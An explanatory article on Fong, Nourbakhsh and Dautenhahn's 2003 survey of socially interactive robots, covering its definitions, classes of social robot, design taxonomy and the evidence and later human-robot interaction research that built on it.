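# The 2003 survey of socially interactive robots by Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn

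## What the survey is and what it calls a socially interactive robot

*A survey of socially interactive robots* (2003) is a review article by Terrence Fong, Illah Nourbakhsh and Kerstin Dautenhahn in the journal *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*. It defines socially interactive robots as those for which social contact with people is central, and classifies the methods and components that designers use to build them. The article belongs to human-robot interaction (HRI), the field that studies how people and robots communicate, work together and affect each other. HRI draws on an unusually wide range of disciplines. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (Baraka, Alves-Oliveira and Ribeiro, 2019) lists psychology, anthropology, animation and art alongside robotics and computer science.

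All three authors had worked on such robots. Fong, affiliated in 2002 with both Carnegie Mellon University and EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, had developed "collaborative control" with two colleagues. In this system, a distant robot asks its human operator for help when its own perception or judgement falls short. Nourbakhsh, also at Carnegie Mellon, had worked on Sage, a guide robot that spent five years in a natural history museum, and on the Personal Rover, a programmable home robot. Dautenhahn, at the University of Hertfordshire, studied how children with autism play with small mobile robots in the Aurora project.

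### A workshop, a report and an article

The paper grew out of "Robot as Partner: An Exploration of Social Robots", a workshop at the IROS robotics conference, which EPFL hosted in autumn 2002. According to IROS's *Workshops and Tutorials* (2002), the organisers wanted speakers from universities, companies and government to share lessons from working systems, with applications "ranging from health care to planetary exploration". The workshops took place on 30 September and 1 October, according to the IROS programme. By November, Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn had a technical report ready, *A Survey of Socially Interactive Robots* (2002), in which they thank the workshop's participants for inspiring the paper.

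The journal article followed in March 2003, in a special issue on socially interactive robots. It is shorter than the technical report, CMU-RI-TR-02-29, because it omits a chapter of about twenty pages on what people were using social robots for, from nursing homes to toy shops. Only the report covers the disappointing sales of robot dolls, for instance. The two are easy to mix up, and EPFL's online archive holds both files under a single title. The definitions and quotations below follow the report's wording.

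### Ants and individuals

Fong and colleagues start with robots that are social only in the way insects are. In the late 1940s Grey Walter built two robotic "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, which each had a headlamp and steered towards light. They seemed to dance around each other, although neither could recognise the other or send it a message. From the early 1990s researchers built groups of robots that used stigmergy, a principle from insect biology in which individuals communicate indirectly by changing their shared environment. One robot moves an object, and the object's new position changes what the next robot does. Very simple robots can sort objects or push a heavy box this way.

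In such a group, it does not matter which robot is which. Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn call insect societies "anonymous" for this reason and contrast them with the "individualized" societies of many mammals and birds, whose members know one another, form relationships and make alliances. Dautenhahn had drawn the same distinction in *Ants don't have Friends*, an earlier essay from the University of Reading, observing that when someone removes a single bee from a hive, the others do not search for it. Among primates, recognizing individuals allows for attachment, shifting hierarchies and learning from one another.

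The survey is about robots of the second sort. As background, Fong and colleagues quote a definition from Dautenhahn and Billard (1999), in *Bringing up robots or - the psychology of socially intelligent robots*. It defines a social robot as one that has a body and belongs to a mixed group of robots or humans. The group's members can recognise each other, interact socially, and explicitly communicate with and learn from each other. Each also has a history, meaning that it interprets the world through its own past experience. This is a demanding standard, and a robot museum guide that greets every visitor in the same way and remembers none of them would not meet it. Fong and colleagues then adopt a looser definition of their own. Later writers sometimes miss the difference. For example, *User Needs and Preferences for Multimodal Interaction in Social Robots* attributes the strict definition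 to them.

### Seven classes of social robot

Fong and colleagues take four classes of robot from the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal before giving their own definition. Her paper in the same special issue, *Toward sociable robots* (Breazeal, 2003), starts from the observation that people often explain a non-living thing as they would a person or an animal when they cannot easily trace its behaviour to its mechanism. This is a form of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics to things. Her classes depend on how well a robot can live up to the social model that people project onto it, and on how complicated an interaction it can sustain. Fong and colleagues add three more classes, which draw mainly on Dautenhahn's work.

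The technical report gives no examples with its definitions. The robots in the right-hand column come from other parts of the report and fit the definitions more or less well.

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Socially evocative | Relies on anthropomorphism and on the feelings people have when they nurture something | My Real Baby, a doll that smiled, grimaced and made infant sounds |
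| Social interface | Communicates through human-like cues, with only a shallow social model behind them | Minerva, a museum guide whose face went from happy to angry the longer visitors blocked its way |
| Socially receptive | Leaves the initiative to people but benefits from contact with them, for example by learning | A robot by Nicolescu and Mataric that followed a teacher and built up a description of the task |
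| Sociable | Engages people of its own accord, to satisfy internal drives | Kismet, an expressive robot head that dealt with adults as an infant would |
| Socially situated | Perceives and reacts to a social environment, and can tell social agents from objects | Robox, an exhibition guide that tracked visitors and interrupted its tour to get them out of its path |
| Socially embedded | Is socially situated, has a two-way coupling with its social environment, and is partly aware of patterns such as turn-taking | Pearl, a nursing-home robot that asked for clarification and matched its walking speed to the person it led |
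| Socially intelligent | Shows aspects of human-style social intelligence, with deep models of human cognition behind them | None in 2002; researchers used the humanoid Cog to test parts of such models |

The first four classes are roughly ordered by how much a robot needs to understand people, from a doll that needs no understanding to a robot that needs a great deal. The three added classes do not continue this order. "Situated" and "embedded" describe how a robot relates to its surroundings, and a robot can belong to one of these classes as well as one of Breazeal's. For example, Breazeal presents Kismet as a sociable robot, and her paper is largely a study of how it takes turns in vocal exchanges, a skill mentioned in the definition of "socially embedded".

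Baraka and colleagues complain that it is unclear whether the seven classes are points on a spectrum or separate categories. They propose mapping them by how deep the robot's social cognition goes and how socially capable people take it to be. Socially evocative robots rank lowest on depth, yet people perceive them as rather capable. For the top class, Fong and colleagues require only "aspects" of human-style social intelligence, whereas *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) restates the requirement as "human-level social intellect".

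### The definition

Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn use the term "socially interactive robots" for "robots for which social interaction plays a key role". They say the term is meant to distinguish these robots from those with "conventional" human-robot interaction, such as teleoperation, in which a person controls a machine from a distance, and not to add an eighth class. They draw a similar contrast in the technical report's pages on therapy, where they describe a robotic wheelchair, however autonomous, as a tool like a bicycle or a bus, whereas a social robot would be an interaction partner.

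They then narrow the subject to "peer-to-peer" interaction between humans and robots, and list seven "human social" characteristics that the robots they describe exhibit:

- they express or perceive emotions;
- they communicate with high-level dialogue;
- they learn or recognise models of other agents, which means that they form some picture of whom they are dealing with;
- they establish or maintain social relationships;
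- they use natural cues such as gaze and gestures;
- they exhibit a distinctive personality and character;
- they may learn or develop social competencies.

Fong and colleagues do not say how many of the seven characteristics a robot needs. It cannot be all of them, because Kismet is one of their leading examples and had no high-level dialogue. It strung speech sounds together with expressive pitch, and the skills that researchers studied in it were those of an infant. Baraka and colleagues, who adopt the definition for their own framework, require only "one or more" of the characteristics. They also combine dialogue and natural cues into one item, which reduces the list to six. Their reading includes Kismet, but it also includes many machines that show one trait weakly. Near the end of the survey, Fong and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty by listing "What are the minimal criteria for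 a robot to be social?" first among their open questions.

All of this rests on what Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn call the "common, underlying assumption" that humans prefer to interact with machines in the same way that they interact with other people. They reason that people are already experts in social interaction, so if a machine meets their social expectations, people will enjoy dealing with it and feel competent, with no new interface to learn. This assumption is the reason for giving a robot a face or a personality at all. It is also stronger than the observation about anthropomorphism that makes it plausible, because people may well treat a complicated machine as if it had a mind and still prefer a machine with a switch for some jobs. The authors write that it matters more for a robot to be understandable and compatible with its user's needs than to be as sociable as possible.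 They name research, play, education, therapy and persuasion as purposes for such robots.

### Three hard cases

A robot vacuum cleaner that announces in a recorded voice that its bin is full falls outside the definition, because social interaction does not play a key role in what it does. It would clean the floor just as well if the voice broke. Breazeal (2002) took a similar view of such household machines. Her November 2002 talk, *Designing Sociable Robots*, contrasts the robot as "sociable partner" with the robot as tool, and includes vacuuming among its examples of the tool's work.

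The list of characteristics makes this less clear. Fong and colleagues allow that recorded speech may be enough for dialogue in some applications, and one of the five personality types they find in social robots is "tool-like", for "smart appliances" whose main trait is dependability. If a robot needs only "one or more" of the characteristics, a reliable vacuum cleaner with a voice could arguably count as socially interactive. It is better to classify a robot by whether social interaction plays a key role for it, and to treat the list as a description of typical socially interactive robots. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) reports a related distinction from Kanda and Ishiguro, between robots that merely encounter people and robots with purpose-built social features such as voices or expressive faces. The talking vacuum cleaner would fall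 into the second group, which is a reason to classify it by the role of social interaction instead.

A remotely driven robot with a face is harder to classify, because the survey's definition excludes teleoperation but the survey includes Sparky, a small "telerobotic" creature with movable eyebrows, eyelids and lips. Fong and colleagues discuss Sparky's face and design, and describe two studies of how people reacted to what they call a "creature-like social robot". They also list the "robot as avatar", which stands in for an absent human and may have to act socially to get that person's message across.

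The conflict mostly disappears when the operator's interaction with Sparky is considered separately from the public's. The operator controls a conventional teleoperated machine, while a child who meets Sparky in a public place sees a creature that smiles and frowns, and the social exchange is the whole point. The definition does not settle whether the robot itself must have the abilities on the list. Sparky displays emotion, but the operator may be the one who notices that the child is bored. The survey's wording does not require autonomy, though later definitions often do. Bartneck and Forlizzi's 2004 definition, which *The Design Space of Social Robots* (2018) quotes, covers only an "autonomous or semi-autonomous robot".

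Fong and colleagues treat embodiment as the degree to which a system and its environment can affect each other, so they conclude that social robots "do not necessarily need a physical body". They suggest that conversational agents might be as embodied as a robot that can barely move. *Are friends electric?*, a later paper on relationships between people and robots, defines robots as physical machines, which excludes a chatbot that has no body.

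The book they cite there is about embodied conversational agents, which are animated characters with a face and gestures on a screen. Breazeal (2003), in *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, classes systems that people use only by speech or typing as disembodied, and this would include a program that only exchanges typed text. Such a program could still hold a dialogue, keep a model of its user and show a consistent personality, and conversation could be its entire function. It would then satisfy the key-role test better than the vacuum cleaner does. Whether it fits the definition would depend on whether exchanging words is enough mutual influence to make it a robot, and the authors give no threshold for this.

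## The taxonomy: two ways to design and eight things to decide

Fong and colleagues first divide socially interactive robots by design approach. A biologically inspired robot internally simulates the social intelligence of living creatures, while a functionally designed robot only has to look socially intelligent. They then go through eight components that a designer has to consider under either approach, starting with the robot's body and ending with the signs that it acts on purpose.

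### Biologically inspired and functional design

Kismet, Breazeal's expressive robot head, is a thorough example of biologically inspired design. Its perception and behaviour are modelled on the social development of human infants. Its control program tends to return its internal drives to a middle level, so it may respond to an action with surprise the first time and annoyance if the person keeps repeating it.

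Minerva, the museum guide, also acts annoyed. Its moods come from a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few states and moves between them by fixed rules. Its mood changes according to how long visitors have been in its way. Someone who pestered both robots would see much the same behavior, but Kismet's annoyance is meant to arise somewhat as a baby's does, while Minerva's builders used mood only to help the robot get where it was going.

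Fong and colleagues report two reasons for taking the harder route. Some researchers think people will understand a robot only if it has a natural sort of body, deals with its surroundings as living creatures do, and notices what people notice. Others want to test the theories used in the design. A researcher who builds a theory of infant development into a working robot has to specify every part of the theory, and can then change one part and run the same experiment again. Some of the theories come from ethology, the study of animals in their natural setting, which suggests activities that make a robot seem alive, such as play or seeking comfort. Others come from developmental psychology and from research on conversational turn-taking and "theory of mind", the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants.

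The main argument for functional design is that a simple design may be enough. A robot that meets each person for five minutes may need only superficial social skills, and its body or surroundings may rule out anything richer. Video games also hold people's attention without resembling anything in nature. Like other engineers, functional designers study users, work down from a list of requirements, or repeatedly test and redesign. Fong and colleagues warn that repeated redesign may not produce a better robot, because suggestions for improvement are often based on anecdotes.

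The two approaches overlap more than their definitions suggest. Sony's robot dog Aibo was a commercial toy, but its engineers drew on ethology and theories of emotion. The division still explains why these robots are so hard to compare, since success means something different in each approach. Kismet could charm every visitor and still embody a wrong theory of infancy, while Minerva succeeded if people moved out of its way.

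### Embodiment and appearance

The first component is the body. Fong and colleagues define embodiment by how much a system and its surroundings can affect each other, so a robot can be more or less embodied. They compare Aibo with Khepera, a small wheeled research robot. Aibo has about 20 actuators, the motors that move its mouth, head, ears, tail and legs, and it senses touch, sound, images and the position of its own joints. Khepera has two actuators, one for each wheel, and infrared sensors that detect nearby objects. Aibo is more strongly embodied because it can affect its surroundings, and be affected by them, in more ways.

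The channels in this comparison need not be mechanical, so an animated character that hears a person and answers with words and gestures can count as embodied too. The definition also makes embodiment measurable, for example by the complexity of the relationship between robot and environment over all possible interactions. Fong and colleagues propose this measurement but don't attempt it. A simple count of channels would leave out a good deal. Kismet has fifteen actuators in its face alone, not so far from Aibo's total. It can raise an eyebrow, which Aibo cannot do, but it cannot walk up to anyone or handle an object.

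Designers can choose from four types of body. An anthropomorphic robot resembles a person. The face robots from the Science University of Tokyo, for example, have hair, teeth and silicone skin. Zoomorphic robots imitate animals, usually pets, although some are invented creatures. A caricatured robot exaggerates a few features, as a cartoon does. One example is CERO, a small mechanical figure that rides on an office delivery robot and acts as its representative. The task determines the form of a functional robot, so one that helps patients move about may have handlebars and cargo space.

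People form expectations of a robot from its appearance before it has done anything, so Fong and colleagues want form to match function. A robot that performs tasks needs some "product-ness", so that people feel comfortable using it, and one that interacts with them as a peer needs some "human-ness". It should also keep some "robot-ness", so that people don't credit it with abilities it lacks. Sony, for example, moved later Aibo models away from the canine form, partly because of what buyers expected from a robot that looked like a dog.

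The roboticist Masahiro Mori argued that people's reactions to a robot improve as it becomes more lifelike, then dip when the resemblance is almost complete, because the small remaining faults become disturbing or even repulsive. Mori called this dip the "uncanny valley". Fong and colleagues present it as Mori's contention and offer no measurements, but they suggest on the strength of it that a caricature may work better than a realistic figure. They also think animal forms carry less risk, because people's relationships with pets are simpler and their standards for a realistic animal are lower.

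The advice about robot-ness is meant to prevent false expectations, which is hard to reconcile with what Fong and colleagues recommend for human-like robots. They describe the ideal as a balance of functionality and illusion. Functionality means the abilities that human-like interaction requires. Illusion means leading people to think the robot is sophisticated "in areas where the user will not encounter its failings", which creates some false expectations.

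Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn object only to "detrimentally" false expectations, and a false belief that nobody tests may do little harm, so a designer might accept it. But the designer would have to know in advance what people will try, which is plausible for a short museum tour and much less so for a robot that spends years in someone's home. The survey's discussion of dialogue adds to this doubt. Fong and his colleagues warn that a robot's manner of speaking can give people a wrong idea of how it works, with user error as the least of the consequences.

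### Emotion, dialogue and personality

To give a robot emotions, a designer needs a theory of what emotions are, and Fong and colleagues list three. In the first, emotions are separate categories, such as happiness and fear. In the second, they are positions on continuous scales, such as arousal (how excited someone is) and valence (how pleasant the feeling is). The third, componential theory, allows for both.

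Robot faces show the difference. Feelix, a robot made from LEGO parts, moves two eyebrows and two lips to produce six set expressions, including a neutral one, and some blends of them. Kismet's program calculates each expression from a point in a three-dimensional space of arousal, valence and stance, which is roughly how open the robot is to whatever it faces. Kismet can therefore show anger, fear and the expressions between them.

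The designer also has to decide what the emotions are for. They can make the robot believable, show people its internal state, or control its behaviour. Sage, the museum guide robot that Nourbakhsh worked on, combined these uses. One program set both Sage's displayed emotion and its next action. When the robot was "frustrated", its voice became louder and higher.

Dialogue comes next. It is meaningful, according to Fong and colleagues, only if both parties' symbols stand for the same things. They distinguish three kinds:

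- Low-level dialogue comes before language proper. In experiments by Steels, a robot dog learned simple words for objects, for its own actions and for parts of its body.
- Non-verbal dialogue uses posture, gesture and action. It includes social conventions about space, such as how to stand in line or pass someone in a hallway.
- Natural language is ordinary speech or text. Fong's collaborative control system used it for questions and answers about navigation and obstacles, and for nothing else.

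Like Fong's, the dialogue systems that worked were typically restricted to a single topic. In 2002 a robot that could converse like a human peer remained, in the authors' words, "a grand challenge". Speech processing also limited the pace of conversation, but a robot could support spoken dialogue with nonverbal dialogue, using gaze and facial cues to slow a person down to a pace it could manage.

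Personality helps people predict what a robot will do. Psychologists usually describe human personality with the "Big Five" traits (extroversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness), but the five personality types that Fong and colleagues find in robots are closer to stock characters. A tool-like robot is dependable. A pet or creature behaves like a domestic animal. A cartoon has one or two exaggerated traits, such as shyness or stubbornness, which are easy to portray and attract attention. An artificial being has the mechanical manner of robots in science fiction, and a human-like robot has the traits of a person. Omron's robot cat NeCoRo is an example of the pet type. A simple program changes its emotional state depending on whether its owner strokes, mistreats or ignores it.

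Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn ask whether designers should fix a robot's character in advance or let the robot develop one, but they leave the question open. NeCoRo's responses change depending on how people treat it, but a designer chose its character.

### Perceiving people, learning from them and seeming to mean it

The fifth component, human-oriented perception, covers how a robot tracks bodies and faces and interprets speech, gestures and expressions. Designers choose between passive sensors such as cameras and microphones, which are cheap and versatile, and active ones such as lasers and sonar, which send out a signal and are often used to locate people in busy places. Robox, the Swiss exhibition guide, combined laser rangefinding with colour vision and touch.

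Besides having good sensors, a robot should find the same things worth noticing as people do. Fong and colleagues add that it may need to move its eyes as people do, so that others can tell what it is attending to. It was harder for a robot to tell where people were looking, because systems that tracked gaze with cameras alone were neither dependable nor very accurate.

A robot that has detected a person still has to interpret what the person is doing. To do this, it can use a user model, which is a stored description of that person or of a group. The model may contain measurements or something more qualitative, such as a typical script for a situation. The designer may fix it beforehand or let the robot update it. The robot may gather the information by asking, which takes time, or by observing, which is difficult when its users differ a lot. Fong's collaborative control system sorted operators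 into types. The type determined which questions the robot asked, how much weight it gave the answers, and how independently it acted if the operator was slow to answer questions about safety. More detailed models raise privacy problems, which Fong and colleagues list among their open questions.

With socially situated learning, the robot acquires new skills from the people around it. They might teach it directly, direct its attention to what matters, or train it as they would an animal, as Kaplan and colleagues did with a robot pet. The most common method is imitation. It sounds simple until one tries to program it, and Fong and colleagues take four questions from Breazeal and Scassellati:

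1. How does the robot know when to imitate?
2. How does it know what to imitate?
3. How does it turn an action it has observed into behaviour of its own?
4. How does it judge the result, correct its errors and recognise that it has finished?

Suppose a person shows a robot how to stack blocks, and stops halfway to scratch an ear. The robot has to leave out the scratch, translate the movements of a human arm into those of its own, and detect when the tower is complete. Researchers often made this easier by simplifying the scene, for example by using white objects on a black background. Nicolescu and Mataric instead taught a robot by having it follow a person. The robot matched what it observed to the known effects of behaviours it already had, and built its description of the task from those behaviours. This largely solves the problem of translating the person's actions into the robot's own,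 but it limits the robot to new combinations of existing behaviours.

The last component is intentionality, which Fong and colleagues base on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of how people predict behaviour. Someone taking the physical stance predicts that a robot will fall if it rolls off a table, while someone taking the design stance predicts that a vacuum cleaner will pick up dust, because that is what it is for. Neither stance works well for something as complicated as a human being, so people adopt the intentional stance and assume that actions come from beliefs and desires. Fong and colleagues conclude that a social robot needs to give people reason to treat it this way, whether or not it has intentions of its own.

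A robot can appear to act with purpose by paying attention to things or by visibly pursuing goals. The humanoid robot Cog followed a person's gaze, reached towards objects it was looking at and copied nods of the head. Kozima and Yano required more, arguing that a robot must have drives, reflexes, a way of evaluating what it perceives, and a means of adapting. This repeats the disagreement about design approaches, because a functional designer needs only for people to see a purpose in the robot's behaviour.

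### Minerva, part by part

Minerva has many features that the taxonomy covers. Schulte, Rosenberg and Thrun (1999), in *Spontaneous Short-term Interaction with Mobile Robots in Public Places*, describe it as a "believable social agent" for brief encounters with crowds, and report that it dealt with thousands of people during two weeks at a Smithsonian museum. Its motorised caricature of a face, with eyes, eyebrows and a mouth, gave people an obvious place to look. Its expression changed from happy through neutral to angry to show visitors in its path that it was trying to get somewhere.

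Between tours, Minerva had to gather the next audience. It tried combinations of sounds, speech and facial expressions, recorded how well they worked, and adjusted its choices. Over 201 trials it got better at attracting people, and friendlier behaviour clearly tended to work better. In a questionnaire that 60 visitors answered, children under ten were more likely than older visitors to say the robot had human-like intelligence.

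Schulte and colleagues considered these abilities "essential" to Minerva's performance. The best quantitative evidence for this is a comparison with Rhino, an earlier guide robot in a German science museum. Rhino navigated in a fairly similar way but had no such face, and its average tour speed was about 20% lower. Fong and colleagues take this as "some empirical evidence" that displays of emotion help a robot do its job. They make the comparison in the applications part of the technical report, so it does not appear in the journal article.

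This is weak evidence, and Fong and colleagues give the main reason a page later. Each public robot works in a different space with a different cross-section of society, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the robot's behaviour from those of its setting. *Experiences with an Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot*, by Burgard (1999) and the rest of the Rhino team, reports that Rhino averaged 36.6 centimetres per second while moving, over six days and 47 hours of operation, although it could reach 80 when guiding people in the museum. The team attributed the gap to the collision avoidance software, which slowed the robot near obstacles. Many of the obstacles in a crowded museum were visitors, so a thinner crowd would have raised the average speed even if the robot had no face.

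Rhino also gave tours to people watching over the Web, and the team kept the robot's top speed between 30 and 50 centimetres per second during these. If the 20% figure includes those tours, part of the difference was not caused by visitors' reactions. Minerva was also a faster machine. Thrun, Beetz and colleagues (2000), in *Probabilistic Algorithms and the Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot Minerva*, report speeds of up to 163 centimetres per second, about twice the highest speed Rhino reached.

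Rhino also sounded a horn when someone stood in its way, and visitors enjoyed this so much that they kept stepping in front of the robot to hear it again. Others lined up to look like a wall, hoping to confuse the robot about where it was. Burgard's team had unintentionally rewarded people for blocking Rhino, so some of Minerva's advantage may reflect how much visitors enjoyed getting in Rhino's way. A fairer test would compare the same robot in the same museum with its face switched on and off.

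### Overlapping parts

The eight components overlap. Fong and colleagues discuss Minerva's face under embodiment, its moods under emotion, and both again under intentionality. They put its learning under user modelling, although Minerva largely learned which of its own actions drew a crowd. They discuss Kismet's face under even more components. This repetition does no harm in a checklist, since a designer is unlikely to forget a feature that appears several times. But a designer can't settle the components one by one, because changing the face also changes the emotions a robot can show and the intentions people read into it.

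Designers also can't use the taxonomy to predict which combination of parts will work. Minerva used friendliness to bring people closer between tours, when it needed an audience, and anger to move them away during tours, when it needed a clear floor. The taxonomy's treatment of emotion includes three theories and a range of faces, but no rule for when a robot should smile or scowl.

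## The evidence behind the survey and its influence on later research

By 2002 many researchers believed that social abilities would make a robot work better, for example by making it easier to use. Fong and colleagues admit that "little experimental evidence exists to support this claim", and they call for a systematic study of social features across different applications. They also describe about a dozen existing studies of how people see and treat social robots.

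Most of these studies recorded impressions. Bumby and Dautenhahn asked 38 schoolchildren to draw robots and write stories about them, and the children tended to give the robots human features and free will. Khan surveyed 134 people about household robots. They preferred a machine-like appearance and a human-like voice, which only partly fits the survey's assumption that people want to deal with machines as they deal with each other. Cañamero and Fredslund tested 45 adults and 41 children on the LEGO face of Feelix, and concluded that people easily recognise anger, happiness and sadness even on such a simple face. Such results help a designer choose a face, but a robot whose anger is easy to read may be no better at its job. To test whether it is, researchers have to change a social feature and record what people do.

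### Faces, personalities and speech

Nourbakhsh had already helped run an experiment of this kind on Vikia, a Carnegie Mellon robot with a computer-generated woman's face. In *The Role of Expressiveness and Attention in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bruce, Nourbakhsh and Simmons (2001) measured how willing people were to engage briefly with a robot. Vikia tried to lead passers-by through a poll, with or without its face, and with or without turning towards the person it was addressing. Testing four versions of one robot let the experimenters separate the effect of the face from the effect of the turning, which was not possible by comparing Minerva with Rhino.

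Fong and colleagues report that an expressive face and attentive movement can help make a robot more compelling. Broz and colleagues had hypothesized that both features were minimal requirements for effective social interaction, and they write that some of the results were contrary to their expectations. Fong and colleagues don't mention this. The omission matters because a designer with a small budget would want to know whether the features are required or only helpful, which is a much weaker finding.

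The result is also hard to transfer to other jobs. Vikia had to get people to stop so that it could poll them, but people who stop to look at a delivery robot delay it.

Kim, Nagendran and colleagues later studied how people respond to "surrogates", technological stand-ins for a human being. They believe people are more likely to engage with a surrogate that is physically present, but its movements and gestures did not bring the benefits they expected. This is a reason for caution about the Vikia results, but it does not refute them, because gesturing differs from turning to face someone and Kim and colleagues offer their findings as ideas for later experiments to test.

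In *Cooperation with a robotic assistant*, Goetz and Kiesler (2002) had people do an exercise routine with a robot whose personality was either playful or serious and caring. People enjoyed the playful robot more but complied more with the serious one. Fong and colleagues take this as "some evidence" that a robot's charm does not guarantee the best cooperation.

One experiment with one task can't show whether seriousness is better in general or only suits exercise. Goetz, Kiesler and Powers (2003) therefore tested two competing hypotheses in *Matching Robot Appearance and Behavior to Tasks to Improve Human-Robot Cooperation*. Under the "positivity" hypothesis, people cooperate more with a robot the more attractive and cheerful it is, while under the "matching" hypothesis, its looks and manner should suit the task. They found more support for the matching hypothesis. In two experiments people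 complied more when the robot's demeanour fitted the seriousness of the task, and in a third they preferred human-like robots for sociable jobs.

A robot's manner may have to suit the person as well. In a laboratory study with 40 participants, Andrist (2015) found that matching the robot's personality to the user increased the user's motivation to continue a repetitive task. If both findings hold, a designer has to choose among the survey's five personality types according to the job and the user.

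Kiesler and Goetz also ran a series of studies on mental models, the ideas people form of what a robot is and how it works. They had people rate the robot on human-like and machine-like scales, measured how rich or certain each person's model was, and recorded whether people did what the robot asked. Neither the ratings nor the behaviour alone fully described how people responded. Dialogue did more than appearance to form and change the models, so a robot's first few sentences may undo the effect of its physical design, including the faces to which the field had devoted so much effort.

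### What makes a robot social?

Fong and colleagues ask what the minimal criteria are for a robot to be social, and whether it has to be modelled on a living creature or could be "an entirely new social species". Designers have since addressed the second question by building robots such as a robotic desk lamp and footstool, which Baraka and colleagues include in their framework for social robots.

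Researchers still disagree about the minimum a robot needs to count as socially interactive. Baraka and colleagues require only one of the survey's characteristics. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, by Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, sets a stricter test, requiring the robot to perform its function primarily through its social capabilities, without needing to do physical work. Kismet passes both tests. CERO, the office robot with a small figure riding on it, passes the first but probably fails the second, because its job is to fetch and carry.

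The two tests can classify robotic wheelchairs differently. Fong and colleagues regarded these wheelchairs as tools, but Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Dialogue Management in Human-Robot Interaction*, found several among the robots that hold spoken conversations. Some ask questions about their surroundings to check that their internal map is right. Such a wheelchair communicates in natural language, so Baraka and colleagues could count it, while Deng and colleagues would not, because its main job is to move someone. The stricter test suits Deng and colleagues' purpose of finding out whether a body helps when the robot has no physical work to do, but it would be a poor guide for designing a wheelchair that interacts politely with people.

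### Measuring success

The survey's second question is how to evaluate social robots, and whether to use measures from psychology, sociology or human-computer interaction. Many researchers used measures from psychology, and Irfan, Kennedy and colleagues (2018) describe the results in *Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction*.

Irfan and colleagues started from social facilitation, the textbook finding that people perform differently when someone is watching. An audience is supposed to speed people up at easy tasks and cause mistakes at hard ones. Earlier experimenters had reported the effect with robots. Riether and colleagues, for example, found that people did better on several tasks when a human or a robot watched than when they were alone. Irfan and colleagues wanted to compare two robots, NAO and Pepper, as observers, but first they checked whether the effect appeared with a human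 observer.

Two experiments, neither involving a robot, found that an observer's presence had no significant effect on people's behaviour. In the first, 45 people matched coloured shapes on a tablet and then answered questions about a recorded story. Their average reaction time was 1.70 seconds alone and 1.58 seconds with an observer, too small a difference to rule out chance. In the second, 31 people did mental arithmetic for 20 pence per correct answer, while a supposed software glitch showed them each answer in advance. They cheated in 24.4% of rounds with someone at the table and 22.1% without, also not a significant difference. Oddly, the people who sat alone said they felt more observed.

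These experiments were too small to rule out social facilitation. Irfan and colleagues cite reviews that put the average effect at around 0.2 standard deviations or less. An experiment needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, and theirs had between 15 and 25. Small samples also make positive results less reliable, because a small study usually finds a small effect only when chance exaggerates it. Journals then publish those studies, and the others go unpublished.

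Irfan and colleagues recommend that researchers reproduce an effect with people before trying it with robots, register their plans in advance and publish failures. They also want the field to develop its own reference tasks. Shared tasks would make different robots easier to compare, but researchers would still have to decide which tasks are worth doing well.

### Separate design methods

Fong and colleagues ask whether social robots differ enough from other robots to need their own design techniques. Ordinary methods, such as studying users at work, already help designers match robots to people's needs.

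Deng and colleagues argue that designing a robot for interaction changes the value of its parts. Engineers normally value a gripper for what it can pick up, but in a social robot, a hand with independently moving fingers is also valuable because it can make more complicated gestures. Companies and laboratories have built robots, such as Pepper and Cozmo, that can't do much traditional robot work. These differences support separate design criteria for social robots, but not necessarily a separate method, because designers can still test a gesture on users the same way they would test a button.

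Later practice has also made the survey's advice to match a robot's form to its function harder to follow. Baraka and colleagues note that people have programmed the same NAO robot to play football, teach children and assist people with cognitive impairments. They compare robots to smartphones, which nobody would now call electronic phones, and prefer "robots for education" to "educational robots". When new software can change a robot's function, the designer of its body has to plan for jobs that nobody has thought of yet. The results of Goetz, Kiesler and Powers suggest that this is difficult, because a face that suits one job may put people off in another.

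### Months and years

In 2002, research on social robots covered interactions lasting from a few minutes to several weeks. Fong and colleagues ask whether a robot that must stay engaging for years would need memory and long-term adaptation, and how anyone could tell whether a long relationship with it was doing harm.

In a controlled study outside the laboratory, Kidd and Breazeal (2008) compared a robot weight-loss coach with a standalone computer and a paper log. People who had the robot recorded their calories and exercise for nearly twice as long as the others. This is some of the best evidence that a sociable robot can be useful, because the study included a cheaper machine for comparison and measured what people did at home. However, keeping a log is only a step towards losing weight, and being used for twice as long as a paper log is a modest standard for a robot companion.

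A robot can also be in service for years without interacting with any one person for long. The CoBots, service robots at Carnegie Mellon, have driven more than 1,000 kilometres on their own, according to Baraka and colleagues, but this is better evidence of their navigation than of their relationships with people. Baraka and colleagues also cite guidelines from Leite and colleagues that robots that see the same people repeatedly should recall earlier activities, react to people's feelings in context, and tell new users from returning ones. One of the CoBots' dialogue programs kept a history of conversations to avoid repeating itself or making unnecessary offers. The survey's guess about memory was therefore good, at least as a description of what designers later thought necessary. Its question about harm is much harder to answer with a study of a few weeks.

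### How later researchers used the survey

Baraka, Alves-Oliveira and Ribeiro use the survey more thoroughly than most. They adopt its definition and its seven classes, and revise its four types of body. Their "bio-inspired" type combines human-like and animal-like robots and adds robotic plants and fungi. "Artifact-shaped" robots look like lamps, suitcases or other things people make. "Functional" robots look like the sum of their working parts. They drop caricature as a separate type, which is sensible because a designer can caricature a person or a dog.

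The revised categories also depend only on how a robot looks at rest. Fong and colleagues had defined their functional type partly by the designer's motive, so a hospital robot with handlebars and a cartoon face could belong to two types. Reimann and colleagues later sorted 69 talking robots into categories that match the revised version of the survey's scheme, and found that 41% were humanoid and 30% functional.

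More broadly, Baraka and colleagues complain that each earlier taxonomy tends to concentrate on its authors' own line of research. Their framework adds the robot's role towards people, its distance from them, and how long and how often they meet. The survey's eight components mostly describe the robot, so two identical robots would get nearly the same description even if one met strangers for five minutes and the other lived with a family.

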